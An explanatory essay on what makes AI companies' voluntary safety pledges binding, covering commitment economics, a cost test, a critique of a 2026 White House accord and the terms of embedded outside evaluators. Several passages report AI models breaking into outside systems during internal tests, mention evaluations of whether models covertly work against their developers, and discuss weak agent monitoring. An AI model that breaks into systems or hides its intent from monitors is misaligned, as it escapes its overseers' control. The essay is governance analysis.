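# Binding commitments in AI self-regulation: contracts, insurance, law and reputation

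## What makes a company's safety promise binding

AI companies govern much of their own conduct through safety pledges, which are public promises to do things like test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, let outsiders examine them, or hold back a model that proves too dangerous to release. Many companies have gathered their pledges into a safety framework, a published document stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Governments have also brokered joint pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight of these commitments, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports an accord from September 2026. Outsiders have no way to enforce most of these pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance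 arrangements, ranks the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample because companies revise them unilaterally and, when one lowers its standards, market pressure pushes the others to follow.

A safety promise is binding if, when the time comes to keep it, breaking or withdrawing it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Companies usually promise restraint when it requires little sacrifice, because no model is near the danger point and the announcement itself earns goodwill with regulators, customers and recruits. They have to keep the promise later, when a finished model is ready for release, a competitor may be weeks from releasing its own, and every month of delay loses revenue. Even managers who meant every word may then find that the company does better by going ahead.

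### Credible commitment and time inconsistency

Economists studied how to make promises binding long before anyone applied the problem to AI. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) examines how people and states convince others that they will do something they will later have reason not to do. They have to change their own future incentives, by giving up an option or attaching a penalty to it, because everyone can see that they will be tempted to go back on a mere announcement. Schelling's short 1993 retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, describes the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

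Schelling's plainest illustration is the right to be sued, which textbooks list alongside the right to sue among a corporation's privileges. The right to be sued becomes a burden once a lawsuit begins, but before then it lets the corporation borrow money or sign a contract, because few people would deal with a company that no court could hold to its word. The penalty also has to be large enough. In one of Schelling's games, a player can commit himself only by accepting a penalty greater than 2 for breaking his word. A smaller penalty would add a loss without removing the temptation, so he would not accept it.

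Whether a promise binds a company is separate from whether others believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only at a significant loss, and calls it credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. Observers may also believe a promise that isn't binding, and the company then gains goodwill without restricting what it can do.

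Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that in economic policy even a well-meaning, well-informed decision maker faces this problem. Suppose society is best off with no houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best course is to build dams to protect them. If the government vows never to build the dams, people see that it will want to build them once the houses exist, so they build the houses and get their dams. Patents raise the same problem, because the prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

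In both cases, the plan that was best at the outset stops being best partway through, even though no one's information or preferences have changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the background paper to Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize treats it as the key insight of their article. In their two-period model, the problem arises because people's decisions in the first period depend on what they expect the policy to be in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period and then picks the best available option ignores this influence, because people have already made their first-period decisions.

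A safety pledge can fail in the same way. Regulators hold off and employees sign on partly because they expect the company to stop at a dangerous threshold. By the time the company reaches it, they have already made those decisions, and stopping seems to bring the company only losses. The analogy is limited, though. The house-builders don't believe the government's vow, so the government gains nothing from making it. Officials and customers may believe a company's promises, which gives the company a motive to keep them loose that the government in the model lacks.

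Kydland and Prescott argue that discretion fails even when policymakers are wise and decent, because it means choosing whatever is best given the current situation. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay.

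### The parts of a binding promise

A promise that changes incentives in this way needs more machinery than a sentence on a website. It has seven parts:

1. The promisor, who owes the action. A pledge by a chief executive may not bind the company, and a pledge by one company in a group may not reach the company that trains the models.
2. The promisee, to whom the promisor owes it. This might be a customer, an insurer or a public authority. A promise to "the world" often leaves nobody with standing, the legal right to bring a claim before a court.
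3. The trigger, the observable event that makes the action due.
4. The verifier, who finds out whether the company has kept its word.
5. The enforcer, who has the legal or practical power to impose a cost for a breach.
6. The sanction, which is that cost.
7. The amendment rule, which settles who may change or end the promise, with what notice and with whose consent.

Schelling explains why several of these are hard to do without. Enforcement, he wrote, requires both an authority that can punish and a way to discern whether punishment is due, so an enforcer is of little use without a verifier. The trigger and the promised action also have to be visible, even if people can see only a stand-in for what they care about. For example, an employer who cannot observe a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid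 to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts it would add to or subtract from, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had done either. Schelling notes that the scheme "suffered from implausibility".

The power to amend is the part of a safety pledge that companies most often keep for themselves. He suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the recipient can choose to enforce or release. By that standard, a company that can release itself has only stated an intention. Giving the power to a third party makes the commitment only as firm as that party's reluctance to renegotiate. A bet with one person is easy to undo, but the same bet with many people may be too difficult to undo. Universities apply the principle on a small scale when they bar instructors from changing a grade once the registrar has recorded it, which spares instructors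 from students' pleading.

### The test: K, B and D

Whether a promise with these parts will hold comes down to a comparison of costs. Let K be what keeping the promise costs the company once the trigger has occurred, including delayed revenue, extra spending and ground lost to rivals. Let B be the expected cost of breaking it:

B = p × S + R

Here p is the chance that somebody proves the breach, S is the sanction that follows proof, and R is the reputational loss that the company expects. R stands outside the product because employees, journalists and customers can punish a breach they merely suspect. Finally, let D be the cost of lawfully withdrawing the promise: the notice period, the consents, the negotiations and the embarrassment. A company that looks only to its own interest will take the cheapest of the three courses, so the promise holds only if

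K ≤ min(B, D)

All the quantities are what the company expects on the day the promise falls due, not on the day it signs. K is lower for leaders who care about safety for its own sake, and some promises are kept for that reason alone. The test shows whether a promise would be kept without such leaders.

An invented example shows why only the smaller of B and D matters. A company has promised a large customer that it will not release a new model until an outside evaluator approves it. Approval will take six months, and the delay will cost the company $400 million, which is K. If the company breaks the promise, it faces a contract penalty of $500 million, with a 60 percent chance that the breach can be proved, and expects to lose $50 million of other business. B is therefore 0.6 × 500 + 50, or $350 million. But the contract refers to the company's release policy "as amended from time to time",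 and the company can amend that policy by posting a new version. Doing so would bring a week of bad press that costs the company $20 million, which is D.

| Terms of the invented promise | B | D | Cheapest course when K is $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $500 million, free amendment | $350 million | $20 million | Withdraw |
| Penalty of $5 billion, free amendment | $3.05 billion | $20 million | Withdraw |
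| Penalty of $500 million, amendment only with the customer's consent | $350 million | $600 million | Break |
| Penalty of $1 billion, amendment only with the customer's consent | $650 million | $600 million | Keep |

Making the penalty ten times larger has no effect on its own, because the company would withdraw the promise for $20 million rather than break it. Requiring the customer's consent to withdrawal, which the company would have to buy for an assumed $600 million, makes withdrawal more expensive, but at the original penalty the company would then break the promise because that is cheapest. The promise holds only with both changes, and only up to a cost of waiting, K, of $600 million. If a rival's launch raises K to $1 billion, the promise fails again. A designer therefore has to test a promise against the highest K the company might plausibly face, which may be many times the K of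 an ordinary year.

Observers disagree about how large B and D are for the pledges companies have already made. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024) held that companies can violate their frameworks without serious repercussions. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), similarly argued that a company can withdraw whenever it likes with little immediate penalty, or none if nobody is watching. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied to the newsletter that this was too simple. The reader argued that abandoning a pledge makes a company look untrustworthy to regulators and staff, and can expose it to claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading shareholders. Teams and procedures built around the pledge are also hard to undo. These losses count toward B and D, but the reply does not estimate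 them, and whether they make a pledge binding depends on how large they are relative to several months of a leading developer's revenue.

### Breach, reinterpretation and dismantling

In an open breach, the failure that most people picture, the trigger occurs, the promised action does not follow, and anyone who looks can see it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments failed to publish the safety framework they had promised. Here p is close to 1, but S is zero and R is small, so a company loses little by breaking its promise, and a larger sanction would help.

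A company can avoid being caught breaking a promise by reinterpreting it. It can decide that the threshold has not quite been reached, that a weaker safeguard counts as "adequate", or that an internal launch is not a "deployment". Schelling called the equivalent move in bargaining casuistry, where someone who wants to back down looks for a reading of the original commitment that makes the retreat consistent with it. Reinterpretation lowers p, because a verifier can prove little when the wording is vague. The incentive to reinterpret grows as the promised action becomes more burdensome. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), relay Anthropic's admission that it had a reason not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold when doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Raising S does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a company facing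 a heavier penalty has more to gain from a convenient reading. The solution is tighter wording and a verifier who does not work for the company.

In dismantling, the company lawfully removes the promise, or the body that guards it, without a breach. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped an implied promise to pause from a policy it had always been free to revise, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Verifiers and sanctions don't help here because B doesn't apply. Only the amendment rule can raise D. If a designer blocks one of the three failures, the company turns to whichever of the others is easiest, so a promise that the company can freely amend is about as strong with a superb audit clause as with none.

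### If-then commitments

Most promises in current safety frameworks are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these documents, and Karnofsky explained the idea earlier in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or development until it does. In the primer's main example, the capability is coaching a novice through the production of a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky's rough threshold is that, with the model's help, a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months would have a better than 10 percent chance of success. A developer whose model reached that point would have to ensure that determined users could not extract the advice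 and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

This form of commitment appeals to people who disagree about when the danger will come. Those who expect it soon expect strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it late, or not at all, think they are agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. This makes it easier to collect signatures, but some companies sign because they think K is remote, and their signatures are little guide to what they would do if the capability arrived early.

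An if-then clause specifies a trigger and what the company promises to do when it is met. By itself, it doesn't specify to whom the promise is made, who verifies or enforces it, what the penalty is for breaking it, or how it can be amended. The company must also infer from tests whether the trigger has been met, and a model that looks harmless in testing may be more capable with different prompting or tools. To allow for this, Karnofsky proposed a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. He did not expect voluntary if-then commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he looked to regulation for that.

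### A model of voluntary pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to test whether voluntary promises can do any good in a race. Two developers compete for a large prize, such as dominance of a market, over about 100 rounds. Safe work costs something and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, v. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer that has worked unsafely throughout faces a probability q of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The pairs come from a population of 100 developers who tend to copy successful strategies.

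Suppose the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. A pair of unsafe developers reaches the prize v times as fast as a safe pair but has a probability q of losing it to a disaster, so the pair does better by being safe whenever v(1 − q) < 1. However, an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so when developers copy whoever does better, unsafe work spreads unless 3v(1 − q) < 1. With v at 1.5, a value the paper uses repeatedly, the pair is better off safe once the risk of disaster passes 33 percent, but safe work spreads without intervention only above about 78 percent. A pledge would have to get developers to work safely when the risk is between these two levels.

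Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks the agreement loses speed as a penalty, but one that declines it can work unsafely without penalty. In one version, the other developer imposes the penalty and loses some of its own speed by doing so. In another, an outside institution imposes it.

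The pledge worked as intended. At low risk, developers that openly declined it and worked unsafely prevailed, which is the best outcome for the racers there. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the winners were those that signed, complied and punished cheats. At higher risk, safe developers that had never signed took over. A rule that penalised all unsafe work did worse. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, the rule suppressed risk-taking that benefited the racers as a group. When punishment was inefficient, much unsafe work remained in the dilemma range. Developers that declined the pledge gained no advantage over the punishing signatories, because those signatories also worked unsafely when they had no partner for the pledge. A variant in which the signatories stayed safe regardless gave similar safety outcomes.

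The result depends on the generous assumptions that all cheating is detected and that no signatory can withdraw partway through the race. In the terms used above, p is 1 and D is infinite, and S still has to be fairly large. The standard sanction takes 1 off a cheat's speed of 1.5, which leaves it slower than a developer that works safely. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, and halving the institution's sanction weakened the results in the dilemma range.

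Another limitation is that the model's payoffs count only what the racers win and lose, so a disaster ruins the developer and harms nobody else. The finding that unsafe work is acceptable at low risk therefore does not extend to accidents that harm outsiders. The model does support a narrower conclusion, that joining a commitment can be voluntary if sanctions for breaking it are compulsory. Han and colleagues call the sanction essential and expect that a global race would need an international institution to apply it.

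### The case for leaving pledges flexible

A binding promise can still be a bad one. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Wildeford argues that rules written in anticipation of a problem are hard to get right, and cites the American law on environmental review, under which full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects. On this view, companies should use voluntary pledges to find out what works before it becomes law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) likewise credits voluntary commitments with letting government and industry adapt as AI systems change. Williams and Freund add that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a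 commitment on paper that it will not follow.

In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk management framework to change dramatically. In a separate exchange there, a critic told another participant that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Both are right, but about different parts of the promise. Karnofsky's point is a reason to have an amendment rule, but not a reason for the company to be the only party to it.

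Commercial contracts run for decades and change whenever both sides agree. A safety promise could allow revision after a notice period longer than any lead the company might gain by rushing, or with the consent of a body that has no stake in the release. It could also limit amendments to models whose training has not yet begun, so that the company could correct a bad rule for later models but not escape it for the current one. Each of these terms is meant to keep D low for a correction and high for an escape. No rule will separate the two perfectly. An outside body may be slow or ill-informed and may refuse a sound change, and Anthropic has argued that well-established organisations for broad external review do not yet exist.

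Competition is the hardest case for any such rule. If a company keeps its promise while a reckless rival pulls ahead, K may be enormous and nobody may be safer. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore allows early pledges to include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a developer outside the system is close to building a more capable model. If the company itself judges how close the rival is, D falls to almost nothing just when K is highest. Having somebody else make that judgement gives the company the same protection and weakens the promise far less.

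## Wording the promise and checking that it is kept

Outsiders have to be able to tell whether a company is keeping its promise, no matter who can amend it. That depends on the wording and on whether someone has enough access to check. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is a convenient example because it is one page long and several of the largest developers signed it.

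Six executives signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) recounts.

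The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, both in training and in deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
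2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

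### Testing the accord's wording

Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he points out that the signatories introduce the four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". He argues that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody could show such a statement to be false. A company that implements nothing can still believe it should. Martin prefers "will" or "shall", but the only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

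Another sentence in the accord is firmer than Martin's reading suggests. The signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company would have trouble reconciling the text with a decision to hire no outside assessor, but much less trouble if it hired a friendly one for a week, because the accord sets no minimum for the work.

The law required the agreements that Martin's committee negotiated to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin applies the same standard to the accord and finds promising ideas in it, but concludes that the signatories left it to others to make the accord meet that standard.

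An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the risk. Under the accord, the outside assessor checks whether the controls are operating as intended, and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company sets its monitoring system to check one in every thousand actions by its AI agents. If the system does this reliably, an honest auditor has to report that it is operating as intended, even though it would miss most break-ins. The signatories apply the word "robust" to the internal controls, which could have set a higher standard, but the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine whether a control is robust.

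Verification is no better defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The assessors report to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence, but they did not commit to publishing anything. They also set no deadlines, so nobody can show that a company is late if it still has no auditor after a year.

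The accord specifies no consequences for a breach. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he said he thought it was "morally binding". In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said the main legal route to enforcement would be the existing law against deceptive trade practices.

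Officials who review foreign investment can insist on stricter terms because an investor who refuses may lose the deal. The companies at the White House needed no approval, so the government could offer little in return for the word "shall" beyond the hope of avoiding regulation. Martin argues that moving staff and computing power into safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability, and that the accord does nothing to change this. He cites Anthropic's operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion, to show how much pressure a company may be under.

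### The favourable reading and the critical one

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, sees much of this looseness as a strength. Companies can choose an auditor they trust without waiting for the government to license one, and the auditor may find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt. If an accident does happen, the audit record would help courts judge whether the company was reckless or had missed something that even the best practices of the time did not cover.

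In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution also objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an auditor the company chose and can replace will report bad news. Cato's argument about the courts depends on the auditor doing so, because a lenient auditor's record would make a reckless company look careful. The accord's only safeguard against this is the word "independent".

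Cato recognises that vague wording also puts the companies at risk. If nobody knows what "robust" means or which sanctions are available, a government that dislikes a company can call its controls inadequate and punish it with little justification. It is also unclear whether a clean audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. A company that expects to keep its word therefore has its own reason to want precise terms. Cato also points out that a new developer could decline to sign, which precise terms would not prevent.

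### Scope and expiry in the earlier commitments

David Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter, noted that the accord closely echoed the commitments President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, as saying that its drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the 2023 text, too, left out who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Unlike the accord, the 2023 text included clauses on scope and expiry, but both are easy to read in different ways.

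The scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that commitments mentioning particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it illustrates with models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model released since. If it means the date of each new release, the clause covers only models more powerful than any already released, and a company whose model merely equals its rival's best is exempt from those commitments. The word "overall" could also exclude a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else.

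The companies also said that they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* raised the concern that American legislation might take a long time. For a drafter, it is at least as serious a problem that the commitments could end too early. The clause does not settle whether a state or foreign law would count, or whether a law on one of the issues would end the commitments on all the others, so each company can decide for itself. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) of that September, kept the expiry clause and added that responsibilities vary with a company's role and that risk management varies with a system's capabilities. This gave each signatory more room to decide what applied to it.

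Sixteen companies from China, South Korea, the United States and the United Arab Emirates made commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that these were not binding either. The number of signatories later rose to twenty. The Seoul text applies to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It has no expiry date, and companies may change their approach if they disclose and explain the change. Most usefully, it gave each company until the next summit, held in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Researchers could therefore count the eight companies that missed the deadline, but nobody could make such a count for the 2026 accord.

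### Redrafting one clause

The accord's third layer, outside assessment, is a promise that could be worded more tightly. In the original, each company "should" partner with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls are operating as intended. The invented version below covers only one danger, a model that breaks into computer systems. The quoted sentences, read in order, form the new clause, and each is followed by the flexibility the company would give up.

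1. **Actor.** "This clause binds Example AI, Inc. and every company under its control." The company can no longer avoid the duty by training or running a model through a subsidiary.
2. **Duty.** "The company shall not put a model into use until an outside evaluator has assessed in writing whether the company's controls would detect and stop the model if it tried to enter a computer system without permission." The company gives up launching on its own schedule and has to hear, on the record, that its controls are weak. It may still go ahead after a bad assessment. A duty to obtain the evaluator's approval would cost far more, since an outsider would then control the launch.
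3. **Trigger.** "A model is in use once anyone other than its testers can run it, or once it can act on the company's internal network without a person approving each step." The company can no longer say that an internal launch is not a deployment. The trigger will also catch some harmless models.
4. **Deadline.** "The evaluator shall have 30 days with the finished model, and the company shall publish the assessment within 14 days of receiving it. If the evaluator has delivered nothing after 45 days, the company may proceed and shall say so publicly." Each model waits at least a month unless the company can use that time for other preparations. The 45-day limit stops a slow evaluator from holding up a launch indefinitely.
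5. **Evidence.** "The company shall give the evaluator the model, its training and monitoring records, all incident reports, and private interviews with any employee the evaluator selects." This takes staff time and puts trade secrets in more hands. It also creates a written record that someone suing the company may later demand.
6. **Verifier.** "The evaluator shall own no shares in the company, shall receive its whole fee in advance, and may publish without the company's approval, leaving out only customer data, legally privileged material and trade secrets on a list fixed beforehand. The company may not end the evaluator's access early." The company loses its usual means of softening a report, which are to withhold payment, access or permission.
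7. **Amendment rule.** "The company may change this clause on 180 days' public notice, and no change applies to a model whose training began before the notice period ended." If the clause contains a mistake, the company has to live with it for half a year, and for longer with models already in training.

The added trigger, deadline and evidence raise p, the chance that somebody can prove a breach, because an outsider can compare the launch date with the assessment date. The amendment rule raises D, the cost of lawful withdrawal, because the company can't escape the clause for the model it is about to release. The month's delay is the easiest cost to price and probably the one that executives would resist most when a rival is close behind.

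A company can comply with the letter of a precisely worded promise while evading its purpose. Example AI could call 5,000 employees "testers". A drafter can reduce the problem by adding a general phrase after the specific ones, such as "or once employees rely on it for ordinary work", though every general phrase brings back some room for argument. The clause also lacks a promisee, an enforcer and a sanction, so if it were only a statement on a website, a breach would be obvious but would go unpunished.

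### Who can check

The clause relies on an outside evaluator, but people can also learn about a company's conduct in other ways. The main ones differ in how much the checker sees and how much power the company keeps over the checker.

| Method | What the checker can see | Who pays | Who can end the access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Potentially everything, but the company decides where to look | The company | The company | Whomever the company chooses to tell |
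| External audit | The records, systems and dates that the engagement covers | Usually the company | The company, by not renewing | Under the accord, a committee of the board |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, training and internal discussion, apart from agreed exclusions | The company or outside funders | The company, unless a contract or law prevents it | The company, and the public if the evaluator may publish |
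| Whistleblower | Whatever the person's job reveals | The whistleblower, who risks a career | The company, by dismissing the person | An internal office, a regulator or the press |

Self-reports come from the people who know most, and companies sometimes publish bad news, as they did when they disclosed incidents in summer 2026. But Sanger observes that virtually all of those incidents were discovered after the fact. A company cannot report what its monitoring has missed, and it has a reason not to look hard when crossing a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards.

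An external auditor removes some of that conflict of interest but usually sees only a sample from one point in time. That works well for checking something stable, such as whether a company keeps its model weights encrypted. It works less well for a training run, because the model changes from week to week and staff may settle an important safety question in an undocumented conversation.

Whistleblowers can reveal breaches that other checks miss. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that they are probably the only way for the public, or even regulators, to learn whether companies are applying their voluntary standards. They matter most when a company uses a model internally before release, because no customer could notice a problem. Their protection is often weak. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over non-disclosure agreements that seemed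 to require staff to seek permission before going to regulators. Transformer found that the policy lacked specific guarantees and that reports went through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company against them. Most employees could be dismissed at will and lose large future payouts. A promise to protect whistleblowers therefore needs to be as specific as any other, naming a recipient for reports outside the company's chain of command and a remedy for retaliation.

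### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company admit a team of them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

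Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is helpful about access, but it is misleading about power, because bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them, whereas an AI company's evaluators are there at its invitation.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute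 these in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, which excludes, for example, those who own its shares or receive funding from it. This removes one source of pressure, but it means someone else has to pay the evaluators and limits how many can take part. None of these reports mentions a minimum term or a notice period. If Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, METR's right to publish is secure only while Anthropic wants to keep working with it.

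Six METR employees also cannot review everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasting the six with the teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure at large banks. Krell sells security services, but a rough calculation supports his point. Axios reported, according to Common Dreams, that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. If Anthropic's share were 10,000 and each METR employee reviewed five a day, the team would need 333 working days doing nothing else. The evaluators have to sample, so it matters that they, and not the company, choose what to review.

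On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main terms. Each assessor receives what its evaluation needs, which may include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The access to source code is notable because Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR. The terms are narrower in other respects, because OpenAI gives each assessor a defined project instead of an employee's general access.

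Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. The team will investigate whether training gave models an incentive to do so, whether they behave this way under demanding tests, whether this has already happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

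Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no log of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one person's mistaken recollection, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over undocumented evidence, which embedding was meant to capture.

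### Disputes, delays and redactions

Within weeks of the accord, people disagreed about what the companies had agreed to. Sanger wrote that they had promised to let outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm about problems. Mehta also spoke of an independent evaluator "inside the companies". The text mentions only partnering with an external auditor or evaluator, which a company could do through an annual visit. Both men may have had Amodei's proposal in mind.

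OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the looser accord, which thezvi considers plausible, and did not mention Altman's stricter pledge of 12 September. The agreements fall short of that pledge, thezvi argues, because the assessors do not have employee-level access. OpenAI may yet extend the pilot. But if it lets the Apollo project lapse after four months, continuing access will end without OpenAI breaking the agreement or having to withdraw its promise.

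Delay is harder to prove because few of these promises include dates. In mid-October the nonprofit SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. CNA's account mentions no due date for the review, and any warning in it would come at least six weeks after the report. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow timely publication, private staff interviews, and openness about redactions and limits on access. "Timely" is vague in the same way as "robust", and specifying a number of days would fix that.

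Redactions cause trouble because some trade secrets are also safety evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, and a person familiar with such dealings described disputes over this kind of information. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, the company would want to hide the design from competitors, while an evaluator would want to warn that monitoring had become harder. A fixed list of what may be redacted helps, as does the right to dispute a redaction publicly, but readers still can't judge who is right. An arbitrator allowed to see the withheld passage could settle the dispute without disclosing the secret.

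Evaluators without the right to publish are in the weakest position. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

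Letting a company approve which reviews are published distorts the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and approves all the favourable ones but only one critical one. The public sees six favourable reviews out of seven. The company could keep a public register of every review it commissions, with its start date, which would show that some were not published without revealing their findings.

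## Putting the promise into a contract

A contract can supply the promisee, enforcer and sanction that the redrafted clause for Example AI lacked. The other party becomes the promisee, a court can enforce the terms, and the remedy for breach is the sanction.

### Turning a pledge into a contract

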